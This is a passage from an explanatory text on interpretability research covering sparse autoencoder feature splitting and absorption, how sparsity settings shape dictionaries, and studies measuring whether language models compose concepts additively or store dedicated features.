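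The result assumes that the SAE may use exactly K active latents, that its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that no feature always accompanies another. Intuitively, compounds are inconvenient when their parts also occur separately. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree somewhere else, this person would also need a word for "no sidewalk", so separate words for tree and sidewalk are more efficient.

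The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to √m, where m is the number of latents in the dictionary. Ignoring the unknown constant, that is 64 features for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 362 for one of 131,072. In simulations where the researchers knew the true features, the dictionaries recovered a much larger share of them.

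Different sparsity constraints explain why this theory also seems to conflict with the finding that an unlimited dictionary can end up with one latent per data point. That finding concerns an L1 penalty, which always rewards replacing two active latents with one, whereas the atomic theory limits only the number of active latents. Once a dictionary contains every atomic feature and can activate K latents, its error is zero, so further splitting cannot improve it. However, the theory does not rule out compounds in a dictionary with more than M latents, and nobody knows M for a real model.

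### Parents and children

A parent feature is active whenever its child is, so Peng and colleagues prove a separate recovery result for families of one parent and two children. The result predicts that a large enough dictionary has a latent for each of the three features, firing on the same inputs as that feature.

The earlier absorption experiments seem to contradict this, because an SAE with exactly one latent per feature still merged parent and child. The results differ partly because the experiments assume different feature strengths. Peng and colleagues allow a child to be stronger than its parent. Suppose "animal" has strength 0.2 and "dog" has strength 1. A latent that adds both directions in equal amounts supplies 0.8 too much of "animal", and the general "animal" latent cannot subtract the excess because its value cannot fall below zero, so absorption makes the reconstruction worse.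 In the original toy model, parent and child always had the same strength, so absorption did not add reconstruction error. It is an open question which assumption is closer to a real language model.

For dictionaries that are too small or too sparse, they offer what they call a molecular account. A molecule is a compound latent that combines several atomic directions. In their example, a network has features for "pet", "cat" and "dog", and every input is either a pet cat or a pet dog:

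- With one latent, the best direction is a mixture of twice "pet" plus "cat" plus "dog". It fires on both animals, so it looks like a latent for pets.
- With two latents, the best directions are "pet + cat" and "pet + dog". No latent fires on all pets.
- With three latents, the SAE can represent "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately, and the latent for pets returns.

The last step also requires that two latents can fire at once. If only one can fire at a time, the two molecules remain the best solution on these inputs, no matter how many latents are available.

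The same explanation applies to latents that mix loosely related concepts. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. In a dictionary of 131,072, the three concepts had separate latents.

### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs on the vectors of about 90 million texts, with dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072. The limit k was 32 for sizes up to 4,096, 128 for the two largest, and 64 for those in between.

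The first prediction is that many latents in a small dictionary have a match in every larger one. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger sizes. For sizes between 16,384 and 65,536, latents with lasting matches also tended to be more common, which fits the recovery principle.

Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. This standard is loose here, because "blue" and "blue square" would pass with a similarity of 0.71. A second test, which is harder to pass by accident, compared when latents fire. If blue and square each occur independently on one input in ten, a "blue" latent and a "blue square" latent have a correlation of about 0.3, below the threshold of 0.7. By this measure, 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents had lasting matches, so most of the stability appears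 to be real.

The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different data share latents. Peng and colleagues compared five training sets, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Depending on the pair, 26% to 59% of latents matched, although some pairs had training data in common. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, at most 15% matched, and the median was 1%.

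To test the third prediction, about hierarchies, the team looked for single latents that identified first letters and two-letter prefixes, continents and countries, and groups of organisms from kingdoms down to genera. At every level, average recovery was best in one of the two largest dictionaries. The largest Gemini dictionary also contained about 115,000 pairs of latents that behaved like parent and child, such as "jazz" and "John Coltrane".

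These results support the existence of stable latents, but a stable latent isn't necessarily atomic, since a common compound could also appear in every dictionary. The largest Gemini dictionary has a latent that fires on questions about calories in fast food, a concept that very likely has simpler parts. The model may have a dedicated feature for such questions, or the dictionary may still combine simpler features into one latent. The experiments did not include pairs of independent concepts, such as colours and shapes, which could help decide between these explanations.

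### Finding and losing the letter "a"

The clearest example of a parent that disappears and returns is the prefix "a" in the Gemini dictionaries. The percentages below are the shares of words with each two-letter prefix on which a latent fires:

| Dictionary size | Main parts of the latent's direction | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.91 "a" + 0.11 "as" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
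| 2,048 | 0.92 "a" + 0.10 "ah" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | 0.85 "ab" + 0.36 "a" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | 0.84 "ap" + 0.34 "a" | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | 0.79 "as" + 0.36 "a" | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| 131,072 | "a" | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | "ab" | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

In the smallest dictionary, one latent fires on nearly all the "a" words. The dictionary with 2,048 latents still has a latent for the "a" direction, but it fires on only 24% of "ab" words. The latent for "ab" supplies part of the "a" direction instead, as in feature absorption. In the largest dictionary, the "a" latent again fires on nearly all the "a" words, and "ab" and the other prefixes also have separate latents.

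Nobody knows the true atomic features, so Peng and colleagues used latents from the largest dictionary as stand-ins and described the other latents in terms of them. In the table, the directions of the largest dictionary's latents are therefore pure by construction. The percentages do not have this problem, because they measure how the latents fire on real words.

In a control experiment, the team trained the smaller dictionaries with k = 128, like the largest ones, and the dip disappeared. The general latent had been missing because too few latents could fire, which suggests that sparsity mattered more than dictionary size.

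But raising k from 32 to 128 in the Gemini dictionary with 4,096 latents lowered the share with lasting matches from 73% to 59%. The theorem assumes the same K at every dictionary size, whereas the experiments suggest that small dictionaries may need a smaller k for some purposes.

### How many latents should fire

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested the effect of L0 using a toy model with five features. Each feature was present on 40% of inputs, so two were present on average. One feature tended to occur together with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE from this solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Its latents for the other four features each took on part of the first feature's direction. When the correlation was negative, these latents took on a negative component of that direction instead.

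Suppose 60% of squares are blue, and the SAE can activate only its "square" latent on them. If the latent adds nothing for blue, the average squared error is 0.6. If it also adds 0.6 of the blue direction to every square, the error falls to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The "square" latent therefore ends up with some blue in it, even though it also fires on red squares. Someone who looked only at its direction might conclude that the network links the two concepts, when the blue component only reflects how often squares are blue in the data.

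This problem doesn't show up in the reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a larger toy model with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 5, an SAE with exactly the right directions had an error of 4.88, while a trained SAE with mixed directions had a lower error of 2.73. The mixing affected every latent at that L0. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct.

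One way to find a good L0 for a real model is to measure how strongly decoder directions overlap with arbitrary activations, because directions that mix features overlap with more activations. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with dictionaries of 32,768 latents, this overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Linear probes that used only a few latents also worked best near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, including the one with an L0 of 59 in which the "short" latent absorbed the letter S.

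There may be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma-2-2B, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, perhaps because the best firing threshold differs between latents.

Too little sparsity can also produce spurious latents. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained small networks on parity tasks, which ask whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. They then trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents and calculated an effective number of features:

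F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is latent i's share of the total activation. If n latents contribute equally, F equals n, and rarely used latents add little. With an L1 weight of at least 0.1, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weight of 0.01, F kept rising, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to arbitrary splitting. A weight of 10 suppressed the features.

The levelling off suggests that enlarging a dictionary can stop revealing new structure, but it doesn't show whether the latents represent components or compounds. In the example with three colours and three shapes, six equally used component latents give F = 6, and nine equally used compound latents give F = 9. Either value could stay stable as the dictionary grew. These SAEs used the same weights for encoding and decoding, which makes absorption harder, so the result may not carry over to SAEs with separate weights.

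### Were the GPT-2 dictionaries too sparse?

The two sides of the dispute used quite different settings:

| | Leask and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 Small | Two embedding models |
| Activations | One vector per token, from layer 8 | One vector per text, from the output |
| Dimensions | 768 | 3,072 and 4,096 |
| Dictionary sizes | 768 to 98,304 | 512 to 131,072 |
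| Sparsity method | L1 penalty | TopK |
| Active latents | 35 to 44 on average | At most 32, rising to 128 |

The GPT-2 dictionaries grew 128-fold while L0 hardly changed. If the atomic theory is right, this would make them too sparse, and latents like "Einstein" would be molecules that a higher L0 could break up. This is an inference, since Peng and colleagues make the argument about Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, not GPT-2's, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test GPT-2.

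The meta-SAE results hint at the same thing. In the dictionary of 49,152, about 42 latents were active per token, and each broke down into about four meta-latents, for a total of roughly 170 components per token. This is close to the L0 of 200 that worked best on the other two language models. But the match could be a coincidence, because the researchers chose the number four and the total may count some components more than once. Training GPT-2 dictionaries with an L0 near 200 and repeating the meta-SAE analysis would be a much better test. If the latents still broke down into the same parts, low L0 would not be the main explanation.

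Dictionary size alone doesn't explain the difference. The largest GPT-2 dictionary has 128 latents per dimension, compared with about 43 for the largest Gemini dictionary. The kind of activation may also matter, because an embedding summarises a whole text, while a vector in the middle of GPT-2 also carries information for predicting the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next place to test their theory.

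### Different seeds, different latents

Before comparing dictionary sizes, it helps to know how much two dictionaries differ when every setting is the same. Training starts from random weights, and earlier work cited by Peng and colleagues found that changing only the random seed can produce different latents. Their own Gemini dictionaries show how this depends on size. The right-hand column gives the share of latents with a match in every larger dictionary:

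| Dictionary size | Match with another seed | Match in every larger size |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% |

In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, nearly half the latents have no match in a second dictionary of the same size trained with a different seed, so many of the differences between large dictionaries may come from the seed rather than the size. At 512 latents, changing the size makes a much bigger difference than changing the seed.

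Leask and colleagues found more agreement on GPT-2, where 94% of latents had a close counterpart in another dictionary of the same size. Their measure is more lenient because several latents can share one counterpart, whereas the Gemini figures include only one-to-one matches.

A "blue square" latent that appears with only one seed is poor evidence of a dedicated feature. One that appears with every seed is more likely to reflect the data and the training objective, but that doesn't prove the network has a dedicated feature, because the objective itself can favour compound latents.

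### Rare combinations

How often a concept appears also affects whether it gets a latent. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of getting one if it appeared about once in every n tokens, where n is the number of latents that ever fire. Templeton and colleagues report that 2% of latents never fired in the 1-million-latent dictionary, 35% in the 4-million and 65% in the 34-million. The threshold therefore fell from about one in a million tokens to one in 2.7 million and then one in 12 million. A 32-fold increase in dictionary size lowered it only about 11-fold.

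The recovery principle broadly predicts this for atomic features, but the same rule would apply to common compounds. Suppose "blue square" occurs once in 5 million tokens. It would probably have a latent only in the third dictionary. A researcher who compared the three might think the largest had uncovered a dedicated feature, when it merely had enough latents to include a combination of that frequency.

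All three dictionaries used the same L1 weight and averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token. Peng and colleagues suspect that this was still too few, partly because latents for places in San Francisco had similar directions, as molecules with a shared part would. In the Gemini dictionaries, as the number of latents rose from 32,768 to 131,072 and k rose from 64 to 128, the typical cosine similarity between latents for "a" prefixes fell from 0.14 to 0.01, apparently because the shared part had moved into its own latent.

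### Nested and tree-shaped dictionaries

A researcher can train several dictionary sizes together in a Matryoshka SAE instead of searching for the right one. It nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, so the first few latents have to reconstruct the activation both on their own and together with the rest.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the inner dictionary has latents for blue and square, and the outer one adds a third latent. An ordinary SAE can lower its loss by 0.06 by using the third latent for blue squares and switching off the other two. In the nested version, this would leave the inner dictionary with no active latents on a blue square and a squared error of 2, which far outweighs the reduction. If the network also had a dedicated direction, with blue squares at (1, 1, 1), the inner latents would supply (1, 1, 0) and the outer latent would ideally learn only (0, 0, 1),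 the part that distinguishes a dedicated feature from additive composition.

The advantage depends on having the right latents in the inner dictionary, whose size the user chooses. If the inner dictionary is too small, it may mix correlated features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite earlier work that found such mixing in narrow SAEs. Nesting also did not prevent soft absorption in the vision experiments.

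Tree SAEs, a design from 2026, learn a hierarchy of latents during training, which can help keep a general latent alongside its more specific ones. Because training encourages this hierarchy, finding a tree in the dictionary is weaker evidence that the network has one. A tree also suits "animal" and "dog" better than "blue" and "square", because a blue square belongs equally under both. Peng and colleagues expect that ordinary SAEs with enough latents and a suitable L0 would make such designs less necessary.

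### What each dictionary seems to show

For a concept with a more general parent, such as "ab" words or Einstein, the apparent answer depends on both settings:

| Dictionary | What it tends to contain | The answer it seems to give |
|---|---|---|
| Small | A broad latent that fires on the whole family | The specific concept has no feature of its own |
| Middle-sized, low L0 | Specific latents that include the general direction | Each specific concept has a dedicated feature that replaces the general one |
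| Large, low L0 | Many narrow latents, often with shared parts | Dedicated features are everywhere |
| Large, higher L0 | A general latent and specific ones that fire together | The network has the general feature and also dedicated ones |

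## Measuring composition without a sparse dictionary

Researchers can test for composition directly on activations, without training an SAE or choosing its dictionary size and L0. If a network composes "blue square" additively, its activations on blue squares should be predictable from its activations on other inputs. Testing this requires labelled inputs and some averaging.

### Subtracting the averages

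Let M[i, c] be the average activation for one combination of two properties. For coloured shapes, i records whether the input is blue, and c whether it is square. These averages always split into four parts:

M[i, c] = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the mean of all the averages. The term α(i) is the average contribution of colour, and β(c) is the average contribution of shape. Whatever remains is γ(i, c), the interaction component. With two values for each property, its value for blue squares is

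γ(blue, square) = ¼ (M[both] − M[only blue] − M[only square] + M[neither])

Under additive composition, blue changes the activation by v_blue whether or not the input is square. M[both] is therefore M[neither] + v_blue + v_square, so the terms in the brackets cancel and the interaction is zero. This holds for any two directions, so a researcher doesn't have to find them first.

A unit that fires only on blue squares does produce an interaction, but a smaller one than its name suggests:

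| Input | Value | Mean | Colour | Shape | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Only blue | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Only square | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Blue square | 1 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The squared values in each of the last three columns add up to 0.25, so colour, shape and interaction each account for a third of the variation. The unit responds only to the combination, but its average value is 0.5 on blue inputs and 0 on all others. The decomposition attributes that difference to colour, and it attributes the corresponding difference between shapes to shape.

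The same calculation gives the interaction share for the formats defined earlier:

| Format | Activation on a blue square | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | (1, 1, 0) | 0% |
| Additive, but with both parts weakened | (0.8, 0.8, 0) | 1% |
| Mixed | (1, 1, 1) | 9% |
| Dedicated feature alone | (0, 0, 1) | 33% |

In the mixed format, the dedicated direction is as strong as each of the other two, yet the interaction share is only 9%, so a small share does not rule out a substantial dedicated feature. A share of 100% would require something like an XOR unit, which has the same average on blue inputs as on others.

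### The same word as noun and verb

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, applied this decomposition to words and their grammatical classes in six language models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Three were Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens of varied text. The other three were BabyLMs, trained for 20 passes over a corpus of about 150 million tokens that resembles the language children encounter.

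The team selected 78 word forms, such as "walk", that occurred at least ten times as a noun and ten as a verb in 41,095 grammatically annotated English sentences. They also selected 49 nouns that occurred at least ten times as a subject and ten as an object. Under additive composition, the average activation for "walk" as a verb would be the sum of a component for "walk" that is the same in both uses and a component that verbs share.

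Each average came from only a few sentences, typically 15 to 19. Because the interaction is what is left over, noise in the averages can easily be mistaken for it. The team therefore split the uses of each word into two halves, decomposed each half, and took the dot product of the two results. Real structure appears in both halves, whereas independent noise tends to cancel. On artificial vectors with an interaction share of 0.100, the method returned 0.101. When there was no interaction, it wrongly reported one in about 5% of runs, which matched the false-positive rate they had set.

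At the final layer, the results across the six models were:

| | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the word | 0.66–0.85 | 0.83–0.90 |
| Share of the class | 0.05–0.10 | 0.04–0.08 |
| Share of the interaction | 0.10–0.25 | 0.05–0.09 |

These shares leave out differences between individual uses of a word in the same class, which make up 56–72% of the variation in the activations. When these differences are included, the interaction accounts for only 2–8% of the variation.

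At the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up each token's vector, the interaction share should be near zero because "walk" starts with the same vector in both uses. It was below 0.01 in every model, and then grew with depth.

As a baseline for the final values, suppose a model had two unrelated vectors of equal length for "walk" as a noun and "walk" as a verb, and did the same for every other word. About half the variation would be in what each word's two uses share on average, and the other half in the interaction. The measured noun-verb interaction is between a fifth and a half of what it would be in that model. The models therefore represent the two uses as related, but they do more than add the same "verb" direction to every word.

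### What the interaction might contain

An interaction could merely reflect the preceding text. For example, "walk" as a noun might often follow "long", and the model might carry some of the activation at "long" forward. To test this, Houghton and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts the activation at a word from the activation at the previous word. They fitted the map on words outside the study, then applied it to the study's words. It explained only 8–21% of the interaction at the final layer, and a nonlinear version did hardly any better.

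The interaction could also come from the model strengthening or weakening directions it already uses for the words and classes, as in the (0.8, 0.8, 0) example. It would then lie entirely within the span of those directions. Houghton and colleagues found that only 7–24% of it did, though this is several times more than chance would produce. Some overlap is expected even with a dedicated feature, because averaging assigns part of its direction to the word and part to the class.

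The team then tested whether the interaction contains information about grammatical class. They removed each word's average and the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, then trained a linear probe for each word on what was left to tell its noun uses from its verb uses. The probes reached 94% accuracy in the largest Pythia model and 90% in the largest BabyLM. Accuracy at telling subjects from objects was 84% and 80% in the same two models. Chance was 50% for both comparisons.

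The probes' high accuracy is partly expected. When there are only two classes, the interaction for "walk" as a noun is by definition the exact opposite of the interaction for "walk" as a verb, so any interaction separates the two uses. The high accuracy also shows that the difference is consistent enough to appear in individual sentences, which a dedicated feature requires. However, the probes worked on individual uses, which also contain information about the surrounding words, and this information may have raised their accuracy.

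None of these tests rules out that the interaction is itself a sum of simpler features. For example, the noun "watch" can mean a device that tells the time, while the verb means to look at something. If a model adds its existing directions for clocks and jewellery to the noun and its direction for seeing to the verb, the interaction will be large even if no feature is dedicated to "watch as a noun". The decomposition includes only words and grammatical classes as parts, so it counts every other difference in meaning as interaction. To find out whether a dedicated direction remains, researchers would have to add those meanings to the list of parts and measure again.

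### An interaction with no use

Networks can also develop an interaction that doesn't help them do their task. Houghton and colleagues showed this with small networks trained on artificial languages. Each input consisted of one of 60 word forms, one of four classes and a context, and the network had to predict the next token. In some of these languages, the score of each possible next token was the sum of contributions from the form, the class and the context. Combinations of form and class had no additional effect, so representing them would not improve the network's predictions.

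Linear networks represented no interaction in this case, and could not have, because a linear function of a sum is still a sum. Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, often represented one. In the widest ReLU networks, the median interaction share was 0.0056, and the method detected an interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected from false alarms.

A single neuron shows how this happens. Suppose it computes max(0, blue + square − 0.5). It outputs 0 when neither property is present, 0.5 for either alone and 1.5 for both. The neuron only adds up evidence and cuts off low values, but the decomposition gives it an interaction share of about 5%.

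A nonlinear network will rarely be exactly additive, so the size of the interaction is better evidence than its existence. The shares of 0.10 to 0.25 for nouns and verbs are about 18 to 44 times the median in the artificial control, which is too small to account for them.

The artificial learners don't provide a baseline that one could simply subtract, because they had one hidden layer, while the language models had 12 or 24. Each layer can move the result a little further from a sum. We would expect the interaction to grow with depth if side effects accumulated, but also if the model gradually built features for particular combinations. Training a full transformer on an additive language would help separate these two explanations.

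The difference between model families is weak evidence that side effects are not the whole explanation. The Pythia and BabyLM models have matching widths and depths, yet the noun-verb interaction was about 0.23–0.25 in Pythia and 0.10–0.13 in the BabyLMs. Pythia was trained on about 100 times as many tokens, so its models may have learned more about how particular words behave in each class. But the families also differ in their tokenizers and the kind of text they were trained on, so the cause is uncertain.

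All six models are small by current standards, and the study covers only English. Grammatical class is also an unusual test case, because a language model must track it in almost every sentence. Most abstract concepts come up far less often in training, so their interaction shares could be larger or smaller.

### Names and roles

A model has seen "walk" as a verb many times, so it could have learned something specific to that combination. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) studied combinations that exist only in the prompt. A typical prompt stated that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and Beth has a daughter, Carol. The model then had to answer questions such as who Carol's grandmother is. The study tested 11 models, with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters, on 14 kinds of relationship, including age order and biological interactions. Models with more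 than about ten billion parameters did well, even when the names were random three-letter strings.

A model could represent the first statement by attaching a feature for "has mother Alice" to Beth's token. To test this, Qin and colleagues recorded the model's activations on a second prompt, in which Daisy has a daughter, Eve, and Eve has a daughter, Fiona. They then copied the activations at Eve's name over those at the first mention of Beth. If the copied activations had included "has mother Daisy", the model would have given Daisy as Eve's mother. Instead, it gave Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as her daughter. The copied activations evidently combined Eve's name with her role as the middle person, which is the same in both families.

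The simplest form of such a combination is a sum:

a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_role(s)

where a(n, s) is the activation for name n in role s. This is the earlier decomposition with an interaction of zero. It predicts that moving a person from one role to another changes the activation by the same vector for every name. The team estimated this vector from two prompts that gave the same name different roles. In a prompt with other names, they added the vector to one person's activations and subtracted it from another's. In most of the settings and models they tested, the answers changed as if those two people had swapped roles.

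The prompt contains several people, but the model keeps track of which parts go together because each name's token holds its own sum.

This is strong evidence for composition in new combinations, including in much larger models than those in the noun-verb study, but the experiment doesn't measure the interaction. An interaction share of 0.1 could easily go unnoticed if it didn't change the answers. The experiment also provides little evidence about familiar combinations such as "walk" as a verb.

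Larger combinations also seem to form late. Suppose a model reads that Beth is Alice's daughter, and then that Carol is Beth's daughter. It could immediately work out and store how Carol is related to Alice. Qin and colleagues tested this with a second prompt that was identical except that Beth was Alice's mother, which makes Carol Alice's sister instead of her granddaughter. They copied the activations for the second statement from this prompt into the original one. The models mostly still answered "granddaughter", so they had apparently stored the two links separately and combined them only when asked. In some conditions, especially with family trees, the answers shifted towards "sister", which suggests that models sometimes work out the combined relationship in advance.

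### Phrases that become units

If frequency favours dedicated features, common phrases should differ more from the sum of their parts than rare ones do. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (Houghton, Zhou and Pluth, 2026) tested this with phrases such as "pick up". The idea came from experiments in which people were slower to notice the word "up" in very common phrases of this kind than in moderately common ones.

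The team trained a linear probe to distinguish "up" as an ordinary preposition from other words in the same sentences. They then applied the probe to "up" after verbs and recorded how confidently it recognised the word. The models included the three BabyLMs and OLMo-3 7B, a larger open model for which they had 4,081 different phrases. They compared the probe's scores with each phrase's frequency and predictability, meaning how likely "up" is to follow the phrase's verb.

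In all four models, scores were lower for more frequent phrases and for more predictable ones. On OLMo's final layer, the average score was 8.25 in log-odds. An increase of one standard deviation in frequency lowered it by 1.00, and the same increase in predictability lowered it by 2.72. In the BabyLMs, the effects were 0.42 to 0.74 for frequency and 0.14 to 0.23 for predictability. The pattern was similar in the part of the speech recognition model Whisper that produces text, but it did not appear consistently in the part that processes sound.

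Despite these clear effects, the probe still detects "up" even in common phrases. For a phrase one standard deviation above average on both measures, OLMo's score is about 4.5, which corresponds to a 99% probability that the word is "up". Most of the signal the probe uses is therefore still present, which fits the mixed format much better than a dedicated feature that replaces its parts.

A change in meaning could also lower the scores. "Up" has little to do with direction in "give up", and a model might represent this non-directional meaning with a general feature that it uses in many phrases. The team tried to rule out this explanation by also training the probe on words such as "cup" and "puppy", so that it had to recognise the letters regardless of meaning. The effect of frequency remained in all four models. The effect of predictability remained in OLMo, but among the BabyLMs it was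 absent in the smallest, negative in the next and positive in the largest.

Houghton and colleagues conclude that models store common phrases as wholes. They assume that under composition, "up" would have the same representation in every context. But its representation can vary even under additive composition, because attention can add information about the verb to the activation at "up", and some of that information may point away from the probe's direction. The results are good evidence that familiar phrases differ systematically from unfamiliar ones, but much weaker evidence that each familiar phrase has its own direction.

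An earlier study, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht et al., 2024), found signs of actual replacement in words and names that a model receives as several tokens. Llama-2-7b, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the current token and the ones before it from the activation at each position. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a multi-token word or name, but not at other tokens. The researchers suggest that the model overwrites the pieces as it forms a representation of the whole.

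Feucht and colleagues used this drop to search 500 Wikipedia articles for sequences that a model treats as units. For Llama-2-7b they recovered about 1,800 sequences, of which 45% were multi-token words or names. But the method found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles, and for Llama-3-8b only 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names. They note that no authoritative list of a model's units exists to check against, so a high score may also be an error of the method.

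Word pieces are a special case because "ort" has no meaning that could contribute to "northeastern". As with idioms, the model has to recognise the whole sequence, but it may then represent it as a sum of general features, such as film, space and science fiction for "Star Wars". The loss of token information shows that the model no longer represents the phrase as a list of its pieces, but not that it has a direction used only for "Star Wars".

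### Errors when the parts are similar

If a model composes, it should have more trouble with combinations whose parts have similar directions. Suppose the directions for blue and square have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and a later layer detects blue by taking the dot product with the blue direction. It gets 1 for something that is only blue, but 0.5 for something that is only square and 1.5 for a blue square. A dedicated feature for blue squares would let the model avoid this interference.

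Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, used this idea to predict which combinations a model gets wrong before testing it on them. They estimated a vector for each part from inputs that contain it, and then computed an interference score for the set S of vectors involved:

CI = maxᵢ (1/|S|) Σⱼ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, over all j in S other than i

For two vectors, this is half the absolute value of their cosine similarity.

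The first experiments used small transformers trained on SCAN, an artificial set of commands such as "jump left twice". The models failed more often on commands with higher interference scores, but the relationship was modest. Among models trained on 4% or 8% of the distinct commands, the correlation between the score and a correct answer ranged from −0.07 to −0.28.

They then gave Llama-3.2-3B questions that require two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, using only questions for which the model knew both facts separately. When the team grouped the questions by interference score, accuracy fell as the score rose, with a correlation of −0.855 across groups. Group averages hide most of the variation between individual questions, so the score may predict individual answers less well.

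Lu and colleagues also tested how models combine a fact with a language. They took the vector for a fact from an English prompt and compared it with directions typical of text in the target language. For every language they tested on Llama-3.2-3B, the score predicted failures better than a baseline based on the overall error rate. On Qwen2.5-14B, it did so for every language except Chinese. They suggest that Qwen2.5-14B, which had a lot of Chinese in its training data, may represent facts directly in Chinese instead of combining an English-like fact with a language. If so, extensive training on Chinese would have replaced composition, but they did not test this explanation.

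The evidence for composition here is indirect. The vectors are whole activations with some background structure removed, and their similarity may correlate with other things that make a question hard. Answering a two-step question also differs from representing a blue square, since the model has to find the author before it can find the year. Still, if models had a separate representation for each combination, there would be little reason to expect the angle between the parts to predict errors.

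### From Osaka to Japan

A researcher cannot fill in all four cells of the decomposition for a parent concept and its child, such as Japan and Osaka, because no place is in Osaka but not in Japan. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether one rule connects many child concepts to their parents. The study covers four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and five domains: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

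For each domain and each level of the hierarchy, they estimated a matrix W and a vector b that approximate how the model gets from a child to its parent:

parent ≈ W · child + b

Running this map backwards gives a direction for each parent in the space of its children, such as "part of Japan". The team assigned each child to the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's activation. They tested the maps on held-out branches of the hierarchy. For places, they estimated the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa.

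In Llama 3.1 8B, the method identified the right parent for 93% of organisations, 89% of people, 68% of places and 52% of research topics, the lowest figure. Subtracting one parent's direction and adding another's made the model more likely to output the new parent than the old one in 67% of cases for places and 35% for research topics. The team included only relationships that each model had already learned, so these figures don't measure its knowledge in general.

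A model with a rule that works for new parents doesn't need an unrelated code for every parent-child pair. The maps worked best when the team restricted them to about 150–250 of the 3,000–5,000 dimensions in the models' activations. The remaining dimensions could encode whatever distinguishes Osaka from other Japanese cities, possibly in a dedicated direction.

The rules also generalized only partly. Maps from one domain often identified parents in another, but using them to change the model's answers worked much less well, and almost never worked for some pairs of domains. Sakata and colleagues conclude that models arrange hierarchies similarly in different domains but use largely separate sets of directions for them. "Part of Japan" and "is an athlete" therefore appear to follow similar patterns but not to share a single direction for belonging to a larger category.

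## Whether later computation uses the parts or the whole

A direction in a network's activations may have no effect on later computation. The small ReLU networks, for instance, often developed an interaction that was useless for their task. A stricter criterion for a dedicated feature is that later layers use it as a unit. If the direction for "blue square" changes while those for blue and square stay the same, the later computation should change too.

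Suppose a layer uses the mixed format, with one coordinate each for blue, square and the combination, so that a blue square is (1, 1, 1). Three neurons in the next layer could compute:

- max(0, blue), which reads only the colour
- max(0, blue + square − 1), which responds only to blue squares but reads the parts
- max(0, combination), which reads the whole

The last two neurons have the same output on all four kinds of input. They differ only on activations that no input produces but a researcher can create. On (1, 1, 0), for example, the neuron that reads the parts outputs 1 and the neuron that reads the whole outputs 0. Recording when a neuron fires is therefore not enough to show what it reads.

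The answer can also change from one layer to the next. The second neuron takes the parts as input, but later layers can use its output as a signal for the whole concept. A network can therefore compose "blue square" at one layer and have a dedicated feature for it at the next.

### The case against looking at one layer

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that researchers are unlikely to find a network's own features by decomposing one layer's activations in isolation. It contrasts features of the activations, which give a short description of the activations, with features of the model, which give a simple account of how the layers compute. The argument has four premises:

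1. Methods such as SAEs look for a short description of one layer's activations.
2. The activations contain structure that later layers don't use.
3. Later layers may divide up the structure they do use differently from the shortest description.
4. The activations alone don't show what later layers use or how they divide it.

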